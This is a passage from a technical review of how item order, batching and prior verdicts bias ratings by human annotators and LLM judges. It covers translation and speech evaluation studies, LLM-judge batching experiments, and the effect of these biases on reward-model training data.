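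Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, having just chosen an answer lowered the log-odds of choosing it again by 0.17 for sentences and 0.57 for events. If a worker would otherwise choose an answer half of the time, this lowers the chance to about 46% for sentences and 36% for events.

The pattern resembles contrast, but in these tasks a "true" item is no better than a "false" one, so it's unclear what a worker would be contrasting. The gambler's fallacy is at least as good an explanation. The evidence is also weaker than you would expect from the number of labels, because ten workers labelled each set in the same order, so one confusing item could affect ten pairs of neighbouring answers in the same way.

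In another task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Workers whose ratings tracked the experts' showed almost no sequence effect (−0.01). Workers gave six other ratings between one anger rating and the next, for example, which may have weakened any link between the two.

The translation task is the closest to rating chatbot answers. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much an English translation kept of the meaning of a reference translation. Each batch of 100 contained 70 machine translations, 10 human translations, 10 deliberately damaged translations and 10 repeats, which helped identify careless workers.

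This time the effect was assimilation, but it was tiny among good workers. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, their next score was 0.03 standard deviations higher, and the translation's own quality had about 25 times as much effect. Among workers whose scores Mathur and colleagues classed as bad, the next score was 0.19 standard deviations higher, and quality had only slightly more effect than the previous score.

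For good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still learning to use the scale at the start. Part of the early assimilation may therefore only be drift in workers' standards. The previous candidate's influence on grant interviewers also faded as the series went on, although that was a contrast effect.

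### What a shared order does to the scores

Mathur and colleagues also grouped translations by the score of the previous translation. Translations that followed a high-scoring one were rated 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order.

These gaps are surprisingly large. The average scores of the top and bottom thirds of a bell-shaped set are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.03 predicts a gap of only about 0.07. The dataset had only 12 batches, each in one order, so translations that followed good ones may have been slightly better themselves. The comparison did not adjust for this, so the gap of 0.12 is better read as an upper estimate.

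When scores were averaged over 15 workers, a translation scored about 0.05 standard deviations below average after a low-scored one and 0.07 above average after a high-scored one. If translations are shown in random order, these errors largely cancel out across a system's translations, so the average of 100 is typically off by about 0.005 standard deviations.

A fixed order of systems removes this protection. If one system's translations always followed the human ones and a rival's always followed the damaged ones, the first would score about 0.12 standard deviations higher even if the two were equally good. Mathur and colleagues warn that someone could do this on purpose. It could also happen by accident if software lists the systems in the same order for every source sentence. Giving each worker a separate random order prevents this.

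### Several translations on one screen

Zouhar and colleagues tested side-by-side rating in 2026. Professional translators rated Japanese versions of 38 English documents, produced by nine machine systems and one human translator. Each document had 12 translations, including two duplicates added to check consistency, and raters saw one, two, three or four per screen. They marked errors, scored each translation from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and could return to earlier screens to change their scores.

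In the table, disagreement is the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation. The neighbour effect is the change in a translation's score when the other translations on its screen were stronger. The average score and the gap between the best and worst systems come from the ten systems' published averages.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement | Average score | Best minus worst system | Neighbour effect |
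|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 72.9 | 22.4 | – |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 79.7 | 17.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 76.9 | 18.7 | −0.6 to −1.4 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 76.8 | 16.5 | −0.2 to −0.7 |

Three translations per screen gave the best combination of speed and agreement between raters. Raters saved some time because they read the source document once for several translations. They may also have checked less thoroughly, since they marked 1.5 errors per segment instead of 1.9. Different raters agreed more, but individual raters were no more consistent when they scored a duplicate.

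Zouhar and colleagues estimated the neighbour effect by comparing scores for the same system's translation when it appeared on screen with stronger or weaker translations. The table gives ranges because the result depends on whether "stronger" refers to the best neighbour or the average of all neighbours. They report no margin of error for these differences. If they judged the neighbours' strength by the same rater's scores, differences in leniency between raters could have hidden part of the contrast effect.

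Zouhar and colleagues consider the effect smaller than the differences between systems. It is smaller than the gap between the best and worst systems, which was 18.7 points with three translations per screen, but six of the nine gaps between adjacent systems in that ranking were below 1.4 points. A system that always appeared beside strong rivals could therefore lose a place or two. The study used random grouping, which makes this unlikely.

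The number of translations on a screen affected scores more than their quality did. The average score was 72.9 when raters saw one translation at a time and 76.8 to 79.7 when they saw several. If a developer has an old system's translations rated one at a time and a new system's rated several to a screen, the new system could therefore score several points higher even if it is no better.

The gap between the best and worst systems narrowed when raters saw translations together, whereas it should have widened if seeing them together had greatly strengthened contrast. This comparison doesn't show how raters would score translations in complete isolation, because those who saw one translation per screen still scored all 12 versions of the same document and could compare each version with those they remembered.

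### Joint and separate evaluation

Seeing items together can also change which features a rater notices. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein distinguish *joint evaluation*, in which people judge options side by side, from *separate evaluation*, in which they judge each one alone. People sometimes prefer one option when they judge the two separately and the other when they judge them together.

Hsee (1998) compared how people judged two dinnerware sets. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favourably, although the larger one contained everything in it. People who saw both judged the larger set more favourably.

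Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, had already proposed that such reversals happen because some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot for a dinner set, but anyone can see that a plate is broken. When people rate items separately, the easily judged feature can therefore outweigh the more important one.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated several of the 1998 studies. With 403 participants, they again found a preference for the smaller option in separate evaluation, with effects of 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations, according to the conference abstract *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025). Support for the opposite preference in joint evaluation was weaker, so the full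 reversal is less certain than the separate-evaluation effect.

The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose one answer gives six correct steps for repairing a bicycle, and another gives the same six plus two other useful steps and a wrong part number. A rater who sees only the longer answer will notice the wrong number, but one who sees only the shorter answer may not realise that two steps are missing. The shorter answer could therefore score higher in pointwise rating but lose the pairwise comparison.

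This kind of reversal isn't a contrast effect, because the rater learns from the neighbouring answer what this one lacks. Changing the order does not remove the difference between separate and side-by-side ratings. Side-by-side comparison may better reveal what chatbot users are missing, but separate scores may better predict their satisfaction, since most of them read one answer at a time.

The translation study contains a possible example. When raters saw one translation at a time, the human translator ranked fifth of ten, one point behind the system Command A. When they saw three on a screen, the human ranked third, 3.2 points ahead of Command A, and the order was similar with four. Perhaps the strengths of the human version were easier to see beside machine translations. But Zouhar and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, and the change of about four points in the gap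 between the human and Command A could partly be chance.

### Synthetic speech and the range of a test

Researchers often evaluate synthetic speech with a *mean opinion score*, the average of listeners' ratings of individual recordings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Listeners tend to spread their ratings across the whole scale whatever the quality of the recordings, so a recording's score can depend on the others in the test. Audio researchers call this *range-equalizing bias*.

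Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias using recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech systems from more than a decade of research. Listeners had already rated all the sources in one large test. Cooper and Yamagishi ran four new tests, each with different listeners and only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources.

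No recording from the best 11 sources received a score of 1 in the original test, but many did when listeners heard only those 11 sources. The source that ranked last in this new test scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally. The largest gain in any of the new tests was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader. Range-frequency theory predicts this asymmetry because removing poor recordings lowers the relative position of the remaining ones, except the best, which stays at the top.

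Sources chosen for their high scores would tend to score a little lower in any second test. But with about 300 original ratings for each source, this could probably explain only about a tenth of a point. Listeners adapted only partly. They still gave high ratings more often than low ones, which suggests they brought some standards with them, as people did in the salary experiments.

A lag regression would miss most of this effect. Every listener in the narrow test hears only good recordings, so the previous recording may have no special influence even though the whole set has lowered the scores. Randomizing the order doesn't remove the effect, because the set contains no poor recordings.

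The narrower tests had an advantage in telling similar systems apart. Among the best 11 sources, the original test found statistically significant differences in 2 of the 55 possible pairs, and the narrow test found them in 25. Cooper and Yamagishi therefore recommend a narrow range for this purpose. But the increase may be partly misleading. In the original test, 304 listeners each heard one recording per source, while in the narrow test 24 listeners each heard 16. One listener's dislike of a particular voice could lower 16 ratings, and a statistical test that treats every rating as independent would then find too many differences.

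Adding better systems also lowers the scores of the others. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people rate systems from a 2013 speech competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. Nine years had passed, so listeners may also have grown used to better voices in daily life. The Irish research centre ADAPT reports in *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* that later experiments by the same researchers found that scores depend on the presence of both worse and better systems, so the passage of time is unlikely to be the only cause.

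The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The tests used different listeners and sentences, so the figures don't measure the bias, but they show why a published score means little without a list of the other systems in the test. Cooper (2025) warns in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* that, for the same reason, researchers cannot combine ratings from separate listening tests into one dataset.

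Comparison recordings influence scores even when every system is rated against the same ones. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners score one speech-compression program at a time next to a clean recording and a low-quality example. When the researchers replaced the low-quality example with a better one, the programs' scores fell.

### Labelling hateful and subjective text

Work on hateful text shows that a sequence effect can easily look more certain than it is when raters see items in the same order. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. Fifteen people judged whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled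 "offensive".

Contrast with all the tweets seen so far could explain a steady decline. More than half of the labels were "offensive", and after forty such tweets a mildly rude one may seem harmless. Contrast with only the previous tweet can't explain it, because in a random order the fiftieth tweet follows, on average, the same kind of tweet as the tenth. The decline could also come from tired annotators overlooking offensive words or choosing the quickest answer. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom but could not test this, because each tweet always appeared in the same place.

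The fixed order also casts doubt on the decline itself. The tweets in late positions may have been milder by chance, and all 15 people would have seen those same tweets. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give, but the 15 labels for each tweet are not independent. If two people's labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors should be √(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 2.8 times as large. The decline in "offensive" labels would then be borderline significant, and the decline in "hate speech" labels would not be statistically significant.

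An annotator in an Estonian project described something closer to contrast. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked people to score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and two of them rescored some of the texts four months later. One of the two suspected that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next text as more objective. Mussweiler's account predicts contrast when a rater looks for differences in this way. But this is one person's recollection, and Gailit and colleagues did not measure the effect.

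### Chatbot answers

Chen and colleagues found no contrast from one Chatbot Arena vote to the next. These votes are useful evidence because the site chooses which models a voter sees. When the better model in a voter's previous comparison was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a "both are bad" vote in the next comparison changed by −0.11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.29 to +0.07). Comparing each voter only with themselves gave a change of −0.25 points. Voters were thus slightly less likely to call both answers bad after seeing a strong model, which is the direction of assimilation.

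The data rule out a large effect of the previous model's rating, but they may not rule out a large effect of the previous answer's quality. A model rated 100 points above its opponent wins only about 64% of decisive votes, so its rating is a poor guide to the quality of any one answer. The voting records contain no answer texts, so Chen and colleagues could not measure that quality directly. They also could not observe people who left the site after an excellent answer and never voted again.

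The same voters became harsher over months. When they judged the same pair of unchanged models more than a month apart, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 2.3 percentage points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month, even on their first recorded vote. They may have formed their standards by using better chatbots elsewhere, as adaptation-level theory would predict. But the models on the site improved at a nearly constant rate, so the effect of using better chatbots can't be distinguished in this data from the effect of anything else that changed over the same months.

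No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the quality of earlier chatbot answers and then measured how people rate a later one. Chen and colleagues propose such a study, in which people would first use a stronger or weaker chatbot on matched tasks. They would then all judge the same saved pairs of answers, choosing the better answer in each pair and saying whether each answer is acceptable.

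*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment with an image model that could be adapted to test for contrast effects. In the first session, the model was correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the participant's group. In the second, all three groups saw the same images, and the model was correct 60% of the time. Between the sessions, the researchers told participants that the model was being updated. A test of contrast would need to leave out that message, because expecting an improvement may by itself change how people judge the second session.

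The number of raters needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift, like the one between neighbouring translations, would require about 39,000 independent ratings in each group. For a shift of 0.7 standard deviations, like the one among clinicians who saw a good performance before a borderline one, about 32 per group would be enough.

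## Experiments on language models as judges

The experiment missing for human raters of chatbot answers is easy to run on an LLM judge. Researchers can show the judge the same target after good items and after poor ones, repeat the test thousands of times, and start each trial in a fresh prompt so that earlier trials can't affect it. When they varied the quality of the earlier items, the scores mostly showed contrast, with the target rated lower after good items and higher after poor ones. When they attached an earlier score to the target itself, the new score moved toward it. The largest experiments show that verdicts often change when an item moves to another batch, but they don't show in which direction.

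### Passages before identical targets

In an early experiment from research on search engines, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked four models to score how well passages answered a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (an exact answer). The target passages were four or eight that human assessors had scored 2. One prompt placed them after four or eight passages that the assessors had scored 3, and another placed them after the same number scored 0. The model scored the whole list at once. They repeated this 20 times for each of ten queries, such as how long a flea lives.

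GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa2-13B scored the targets lower after the relevant passages than after the irrelevant ones, whatever the length of the list. An earlier study by Scholer and co-authors had found the same contrast effect in human assessors. The fourth model, LLaMa2-70B, showed contrast only when four targets followed four passages. With eight targets after four passages the difference disappeared, and with eight after eight it reversed, barely reaching significance (p = 0.049). The experiment included twelve such comparisons, so one result this close to the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence of a real reversal.

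In the shortest lists, GPT-4 showed a contrast effect for nine of the ten queries. For the tenth, on Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, its scores moved in the opposite direction.

The targets were identical in both prompts, so the difference must have come from what preceded them. It could have come from the earlier passages themselves or from the scores the judge had already written for them. The earlier passages in each prompt all came from one end of the scale, so the effect would probably be smaller in a mixed list.

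### Runs of "yes" and "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested newer models with conversations instead of lists. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 answered questions. The answers in a history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced between the two. They were accurate, so a mostly-"no" history consisted mainly of insecure code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals.

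Temkit reports that a history pulls later verdicts toward its prevailing answer, by about five percentage points on average. That would be assimilation, but the published numbers show the opposite. They rest on this formula:

bias score = share of the prevailing answer after the history − share of that answer without it

A balanced history has no prevailing answer, so Temkit used "no" for it. The average score was −0.054, whereas a pull toward earlier verdicts should make the score positive after a one-sided history. The table converts the scores into changes in the share of "yes" answers. The figures for ambiguous items, such as a rude but harmless comment, come from Temkit's regression coefficients.

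| History | Bias score | Change in "yes", all items | Change in "yes", ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 points | +21 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10 points | +16 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points | +4 points |

The headline figure of −0.054 is the average of the three bias scores, so it combines two falls in "no" answers with a rise in "yes" answers and doesn't measure a shift in any one direction.

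Temkit's examples confirm that the formula was applied as written. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano labeled an angry demand for a refund inappropriate in all ten trials. After ten turns of mostly "no" answers, it labeled the same comment appropriate in all ten. Temkit gives this comment a bias score of −1, so a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means a move toward "yes".

Models answered "yes" more often after any history of judgements, and the increase was larger after a run of rejections than after a run of approvals. Only the difference between these two increases is a contrast effect. It is about 6 percentage points across all items and 17 for ambiguous ones.

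The general increase in "yes" answers is harder to explain, but it doesn't come mainly from the longer conversation. When Temkit replaced a balanced history of 50 code reviews with 50 trivia questions, the fall in "no" answers shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Perhaps a judge that sees code on its own applies a very strict standard, and clear examples of bad code make an ordinary program look acceptable. But "yes" was the favourable answer in all three areas, so a bias towards the word itself could also explain the increase.

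The experiment also cannot separate contrast with the earlier items from a tendency to alternate verdicts, because bad items and "no" answers always came together. A history in which the judge appears to have approved insecure code would separate them. Contrast should then make the judge more likely to approve the next program than if it saw that program alone, while a tendency to alternate should make it more likely to reject it.

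A history of 50 turns had about the same effect as a history of five turns. The shift was larger for items the model had been unsure about. The average bias score was −0.135 for the most uncertain items, compared with −0.041 for items on which the model had given the same answer in every trial without a history. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and history. The figure was 29% for code and 6% for meals.

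Temkit also concludes that five one-sided answers have the same effect anywhere in a conversation of 50. The bias score was between −0.36 and −0.39 whether those five came first, came last or were spread out. But the five answers may not have changed the score at all, because the other 45 were balanced, and a history of 50 balanced answers gave the same two models an average score of about −0.38 on code.

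Missing data make the size of all these shifts uncertain. About 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and these were more common without a history (9.7%) than with one (6.3 to 7.4%).

### An earlier score for the same text

Chen and colleagues and Temkit both put other items before the target. Kapetanovic and colleagues instead added a note giving the target a random low "prior score", which lowered the new score in seven of eight models. This is anchoring rather than contrast, because the judge saw no other item to compare the target with. If the judge had treated the low prior score like a poor item, contrast would have raised the new score, not lowered it.

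Small changes in the average score again had a large effect on decisions. The texts were of moderate to good quality, so many scores lay near the 4.0 needed for acceptance. With the note, the acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

The prior score itself may have mattered less than the information that the text had already failed. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities that selected models gave to each possible score. Adding the note changed these probabilities markedly, but replacing one low prior score with another changed them little. Under simple anchoring, a prior score of 1 should lower the new score more than a prior score of 3 would. Every prior score was below the acceptance threshold, and the note also gave the number of attempts, so the judge may have treated the note as evidence that earlier evaluators had found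 a fault. A prior score of 5 would be a useful test, because anchoring predicts that it would raise the new score.

A second experiment used labels instead of scores and gives clearer evidence that the judge is pulled toward the verdict it is shown. Using company data with human labels, the researchers told the judge which label an item had received before. When the earlier label was wrong, 10% of the judgements that would have been correct changed to match it. Seeing the earlier label also prevented 48% of the corrections the judge would otherwise have made.

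A judge's score for an item can therefore shift toward its earlier verdict on the same item and away from the quality of other items it has seen. Both effects can occur when a system revises drafts in one long conversation. A low score for the first draft may lower the second draft's score, while the first draft's poor quality may raise it by making the second look better in comparison.

### The same item in a different batch

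The experiments described so far used deliberately one-sided contexts. Xie and Alanwar studied ordinary in-context batching, where the other items are a random mix.

Xie and Alanwar tested models on three tasks, with 2,000 items for each. The models rated how harmful social media comments were, graded school students' science answers, and guessed a customer's star rating from the text of the review. Each model first judged every item alone. Xie and Alanwar then shuffled the 2,000 items, split them into 80 prompts of 25, and had the model judge them again. They did this three times, so each model judged every item once alone and three times alongside different items.

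They turned each rating into a decision, such as whether a comment was harmful enough to flag, and compared the decisions between two shuffles. On comments and science answers, 11 to 22% of decisions flipped in five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6 to 15% flipped in four models with 14 to 32 billion. AUROC hardly changed in the smaller models, but in the larger ones it rose by 0.011 to 0.057 for harmful comments.

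Models can give slightly different outputs for technical reasons, so Xie and Alanwar also measured this noise. Running the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel changed only 0.5 to 2.1% of the smaller models' decisions. In the larger models, a new shuffle changed 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more decisions than the most disruptive of the harmless edits, such as rewording the instruction.

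The judges didn't treat science answers independently, even though the instructions stated that each one "is graded on its own". The smaller models' judgments changed between shuffles for 6 to 21% of the items they judged with high confidence when each was shown alone, compared with 14 to 38% of the items they judged with low confidence.

Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items in a prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions differed from the verdict the item received alone, compared with 12 to 23% with fifty items. Similarly, in Temkit's histories, most of the change was present after five turns.

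Star ratings were much more stable. A new shuffle changed the number of stars for 16 to 21% of reviews, but usually only between one and two or between four and five. Only 2.9 to 3.9% of reviews crossed the cutoff of four stars. The task was easy for the models (AUROC 0.96), so few reviews were near that cutoff. Batching is therefore riskiest when many items are borderline, which is also when a developer is likely to want a judge's rating.

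### Order, slot and membership

A new shuffle changes three things for an item: its place in the list (*slot*), which neighbours it has (*membership*, in Xie and Alanwar's term), and the *order* of those neighbours. To separate these, Xie and Alanwar built further batches that changed some of the three and kept the others the same.

The results for Qwen3-8B on harmful comments show how the method works:

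| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Slot and order, with the same 24 neighbours | 12.8% |
| Membership and order, with the same slot | 13.0% |
| Slot, membership and order | 14.9% |

Changing everything produced 2.1 points more flips than reordering the same 25 comments, so this difference is due to membership, meaning which comments are included. By the same reasoning, the slot accounts for 1.9 points (14.9 − 13.0). The remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the neighbours and, to a small extent, from combinations of slot and membership.

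Subtracting flip rates works because a flip rate is twice the variance of the judge's yes-or-no decision, and variance can be divided among independent causes. If a judge flags a comment in a share p of all possible batches, the variance is p(1 − p), and the probability that the judge makes different decisions about the comment in two random batches is 2p(1 − p). For example, a comment that the judge flags in 90% of batches has a flip rate of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

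Across the five smaller models and the two harder tasks, order accounted for 62 to 80% of the flips and membership for 0 to 14%. The figures for order include a small amount of numerical noise.

In range-frequency theory, the order of items has no effect on their ratings, so the theory can explain only the part of the contrast effect that comes from which items are in the set. Contrast caused by comparing each item with the one just before it would depend mainly on order.

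The quality of the other items in a batch may still matter, even though membership accounts for only a small share, because random batches of 25 are all much alike. The average quality of 24 random items varies only about a fifth as much (1/√24 ≈ 0.2) as the quality of a single item, such as the one just before the target. A judge that compared every item with the batch average could therefore show a small membership effect here and a large one if a developer put all of a strong model's outputs in one prompt.

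### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

Researchers who study people need clever designs, such as asking about hair before faces, to separate the effect of an earlier item from the effect of its score. With a language model, they can directly edit the record of earlier items and scores.

Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote the target's rating. They replaced the earlier verdicts with those from a batch with different neighbours, kept all the texts the same, and checked which decision the model now favoured. In a second version, they replaced the neighbours' texts and kept the verdicts. They did this for 200 targets per task, with each target in the middle of the batch and again at the end.

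On the two harder tasks, replacing only the verdicts changed 7 to 23% of the decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9 to 26%, so the two had effects of similar size.

Replacing both the earlier texts and the earlier verdicts changed 9 to 22% of decisions, in most cases less than replacing either one alone, so their effects don't simply add up. A likely reason is that replacing only one leaves verdicts that don't fit the texts, such as "harmless" next to an obvious threat. That mismatch may itself affect the model's decisions, so the figures for replacing only one probably overstate its effect in normal use.

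Further edits showed that the content of the earlier verdicts matters, not only their presence. Lowering each verdict by one level changed 8 to 54% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Replacing each with the verdict the model gives that item when judging it alone changed only 2 to 12%.

The model judges the item in the first slot before it has written any other verdicts, so only the texts of the neighbouring items can affect that decision. Xie and Alanwar found that when the other items changed places, 4% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with 10 to 12% in the other slots they examined.

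The edit that lowers the earlier verdicts is the most informative about contrast. If the judge then scored the target higher, it would be moving away from its earlier verdicts, while a lower score would be a move toward them. Xie and Alanwar counted changes in both directions together, so their results don't show which way the scores moved.

### Why small shifts change many decisions

Accuracy can stay almost the same while one decision in seven changes. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a simple model in which the judge gives each item a hidden score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The scores vary partly because of the items themselves and partly because of the context.

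If context contributes 1% of the variance, its standard deviation is 10% of the total standard deviation, because √0.01 = 0.1. Only items within roughly that distance of the threshold are likely to cross it. The number of such items grows in proportion to the distance, so the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance that context contributes.

When the threshold is at the median, so that the judge flags half of all items, the exact result is:

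flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

Here D is the share of the variance that comes from context. The flip rate is 4.5% when D is 1% and 14.4% when D is 10%, so ten times the context variance produces only about three times as many flips. A developer who wants to halve the flips has to remove three-quarters of the context variance.

AUROC falls in proportion to the variance itself, so a small disturbance changes it much less. If a judge starts with an AUROC of 0.80 and context adds enough noise to make up 10% of the variance among items with the same human label, AUROC drops only to 0.79 in this model. Few developers would notice that drop, although about one decision in seven could depend on the batch.

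The model fits the data fairly well. On comments and science answers, Xie and Alanwar estimate that context contributed 6 to 24% of the variance in the smaller language models. After fitting the model to pairs of batches, they used it to predict how many items would get mixed decisions across six batches, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The predictions were less accurate for fifteen batches, probably because context affects some items more than others.

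### What a changed verdict leaves open

Two judges could have the same flip rate for different reasons. One might show a contrast effect, flagging a rude comment after polite ones but passing it after threats. The other might change its verdict after any change in the list, whatever the quality of the neighbouring items. Mixing good and poor items evenly would help with the first judge, but developers would need a different remedy for the second.

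A lag regression on Xie and Alanwar's data could show how much of the effect is contrast. The data include the model's verdict on each neighbour from when it judged that neighbour alone. With that verdict as the measure of quality, the regression would give the sign and size of b. Adding the average quality of the rest of the batch to the regression would show whether the judge also reacts to the set as a whole.

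Their published results do show some systematic shifts between judging items one at a time and judging them in batches. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches. GLM-4-32B went from 66% to 49%. But GLM-4-32B also marked fewer science answers as correct in batches, 42% instead of 54%, so batching made it more lenient on comments and stricter on science answers.

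These shifts aren't contrast either, because the neighbours in random batches are on average no better or worse than the target. They also aren't just a change in threshold. After Xie and Alanwar adjusted the cutoff so that batches flagged as many items as single prompts did, the majority verdict of fifteen batches still differed from the single-item verdict for 8 to 14% of items.

### The direction in newer commercial judges

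Li and Ding provide the best evidence of the effect's direction in newer models, although they measured the effect of the previous verdict, not the previous item's quality. They tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When Gemini judged their 30 research proposals, its acceptance rate was 6.4 percentage points lower after an acceptance than after a rejection (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9 points).

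Part of this raw gap could be false contrast, because a proposal can't follow itself. With 30 proposals, this could produce a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 points, even if earlier verdicts had no effect on Gemini's later ones.

Li and Ding's full model removes this problem by estimating a separate quality for each proposal. It also allows a judge to be more lenient in some batches than in others. All three judges were still less likely to accept a proposal if they had accepted the previous one. For Gemini, only the last verdict mattered, while Claude was also less likely to accept a proposal if it had accepted the proposal two or three places earlier. When Li and Ding collected 100 new batches, the model's 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 transition rates they checked.

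The batches differed greatly in leniency. For Gemini, a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average would raise a typical proposal's chance of acceptance from 69% to about 81%. Every batch held the same 30 proposals, so the choice of proposals can't explain the differences. The order of the proposals may have made the model more or less lenient throughout a batch, or the model may have varied from run to run. An analyst who ignored these differences could mistake them for assimilation, as can happen with differences between lenient and strict human raters.

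The contrast-like effect alone would change few decisions. A gap of 6.4 points would reverse about 2.8% of verdicts at Gemini's acceptance rate, according to the formula that Chen, Moskowitz and Shue used for asylum judges. Xie and Alanwar found flip rates several times higher. The comparison is rough because they studied other models and tasks, but it suggests that avoiding a repeat of the last verdict accounts for only a small part of the instability in batches.

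Li and Ding's data could also help separate the effect of the previous verdict from the effect of the previous proposal's quality. Each proposal appeared 200 times, so its overall acceptance rate is a good measure of its quality by that judge's standards. Many proposals presumably received both verdicts at different times. If the judge reacts to quality, a strong proposal should lower the next one's chance of acceptance even when the judge rejected the strong one. If the judge is balancing its verdicts, only the previous verdict should matter.

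Correcting the sign of Temkit's scores removes most of the apparent disagreement between the studies about the direction of the effect. Three of the four models in the passage experiment, Temkit's models on average, and all three of Li and Ding's judges shifted their judgments away from the quality or verdicts of other items. The clearest shift toward an earlier verdict was in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, where the earlier verdict was about the same text. People rating faces, by contrast, were pulled toward the rating they had just given another face. No experiment that separates the previous item's quality from its score has yet found this pull in LLM judges.

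The evidence is thinnest for the most capable models. Temkit tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their average bias scores were all negative (−0.038, −0.041 and −0.094). These averages combine the three kinds of history, so a general preference for "yes" could produce them without any contrast effect. Temkit's per-model summary doesn't separate the histories, but the raw responses are public, so readers could compare each model's answers after mostly "no" and mostly "yes". None of the studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

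## How order and batching could change learned preferences

When earlier items change a rater's scores, the error affects training only if the reward model learns it. Whether it does depends largely on how developers turn ratings into training data.

### When the effect cancels

Reward models that learn from pairs usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that a rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

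chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the chances unchanged, so a shift that affects both answers equally can't affect what the model learns.

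Suppose a contrast effect has b = −0.2 and the average quality is 50. Answer A has a quality of 60 and answer B has a quality of 50. If a rater scores them separately, A might follow an item of quality 90 and score 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 52, while B follows an item of quality 10 and scores 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 58. B then seems better. If the rater instead sees both answers side by side after the item of quality 90, each loses eight points, so they score 52 and 42 and A keeps its ten-point lead.

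People read one answer before the other, so the first answer becomes part of the context for the second. The table applies the one-line model to each reading order.

| Item before the pair | Answer read first | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (50) | A | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Average (50) | B | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Excellent (90) | A | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Excellent (90) | B | 60 | 42 | 18 |

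After an excellent item, the answer the rater reads first gets the full penalty. A still wins in every row, but it could lose to an answer closer to it in quality. If B were worth 55 and the rater read A first after the excellent item, A would score 52 and B 53.

Showing A first in half of the comparisons largely corrects this. If ten points of quality equal one unit of reward, A's chance of winning after the excellent item is 60% when the rater reads A first and 86% when the rater reads A second. The average is 73%, the same as without a contrast effect.

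### Scores turned into pairs

Context errors cancel only if the rater judges both answers in the same context. Some developers collect separate scores and pair the answers afterwards, so each score in the comparison has its own context error.

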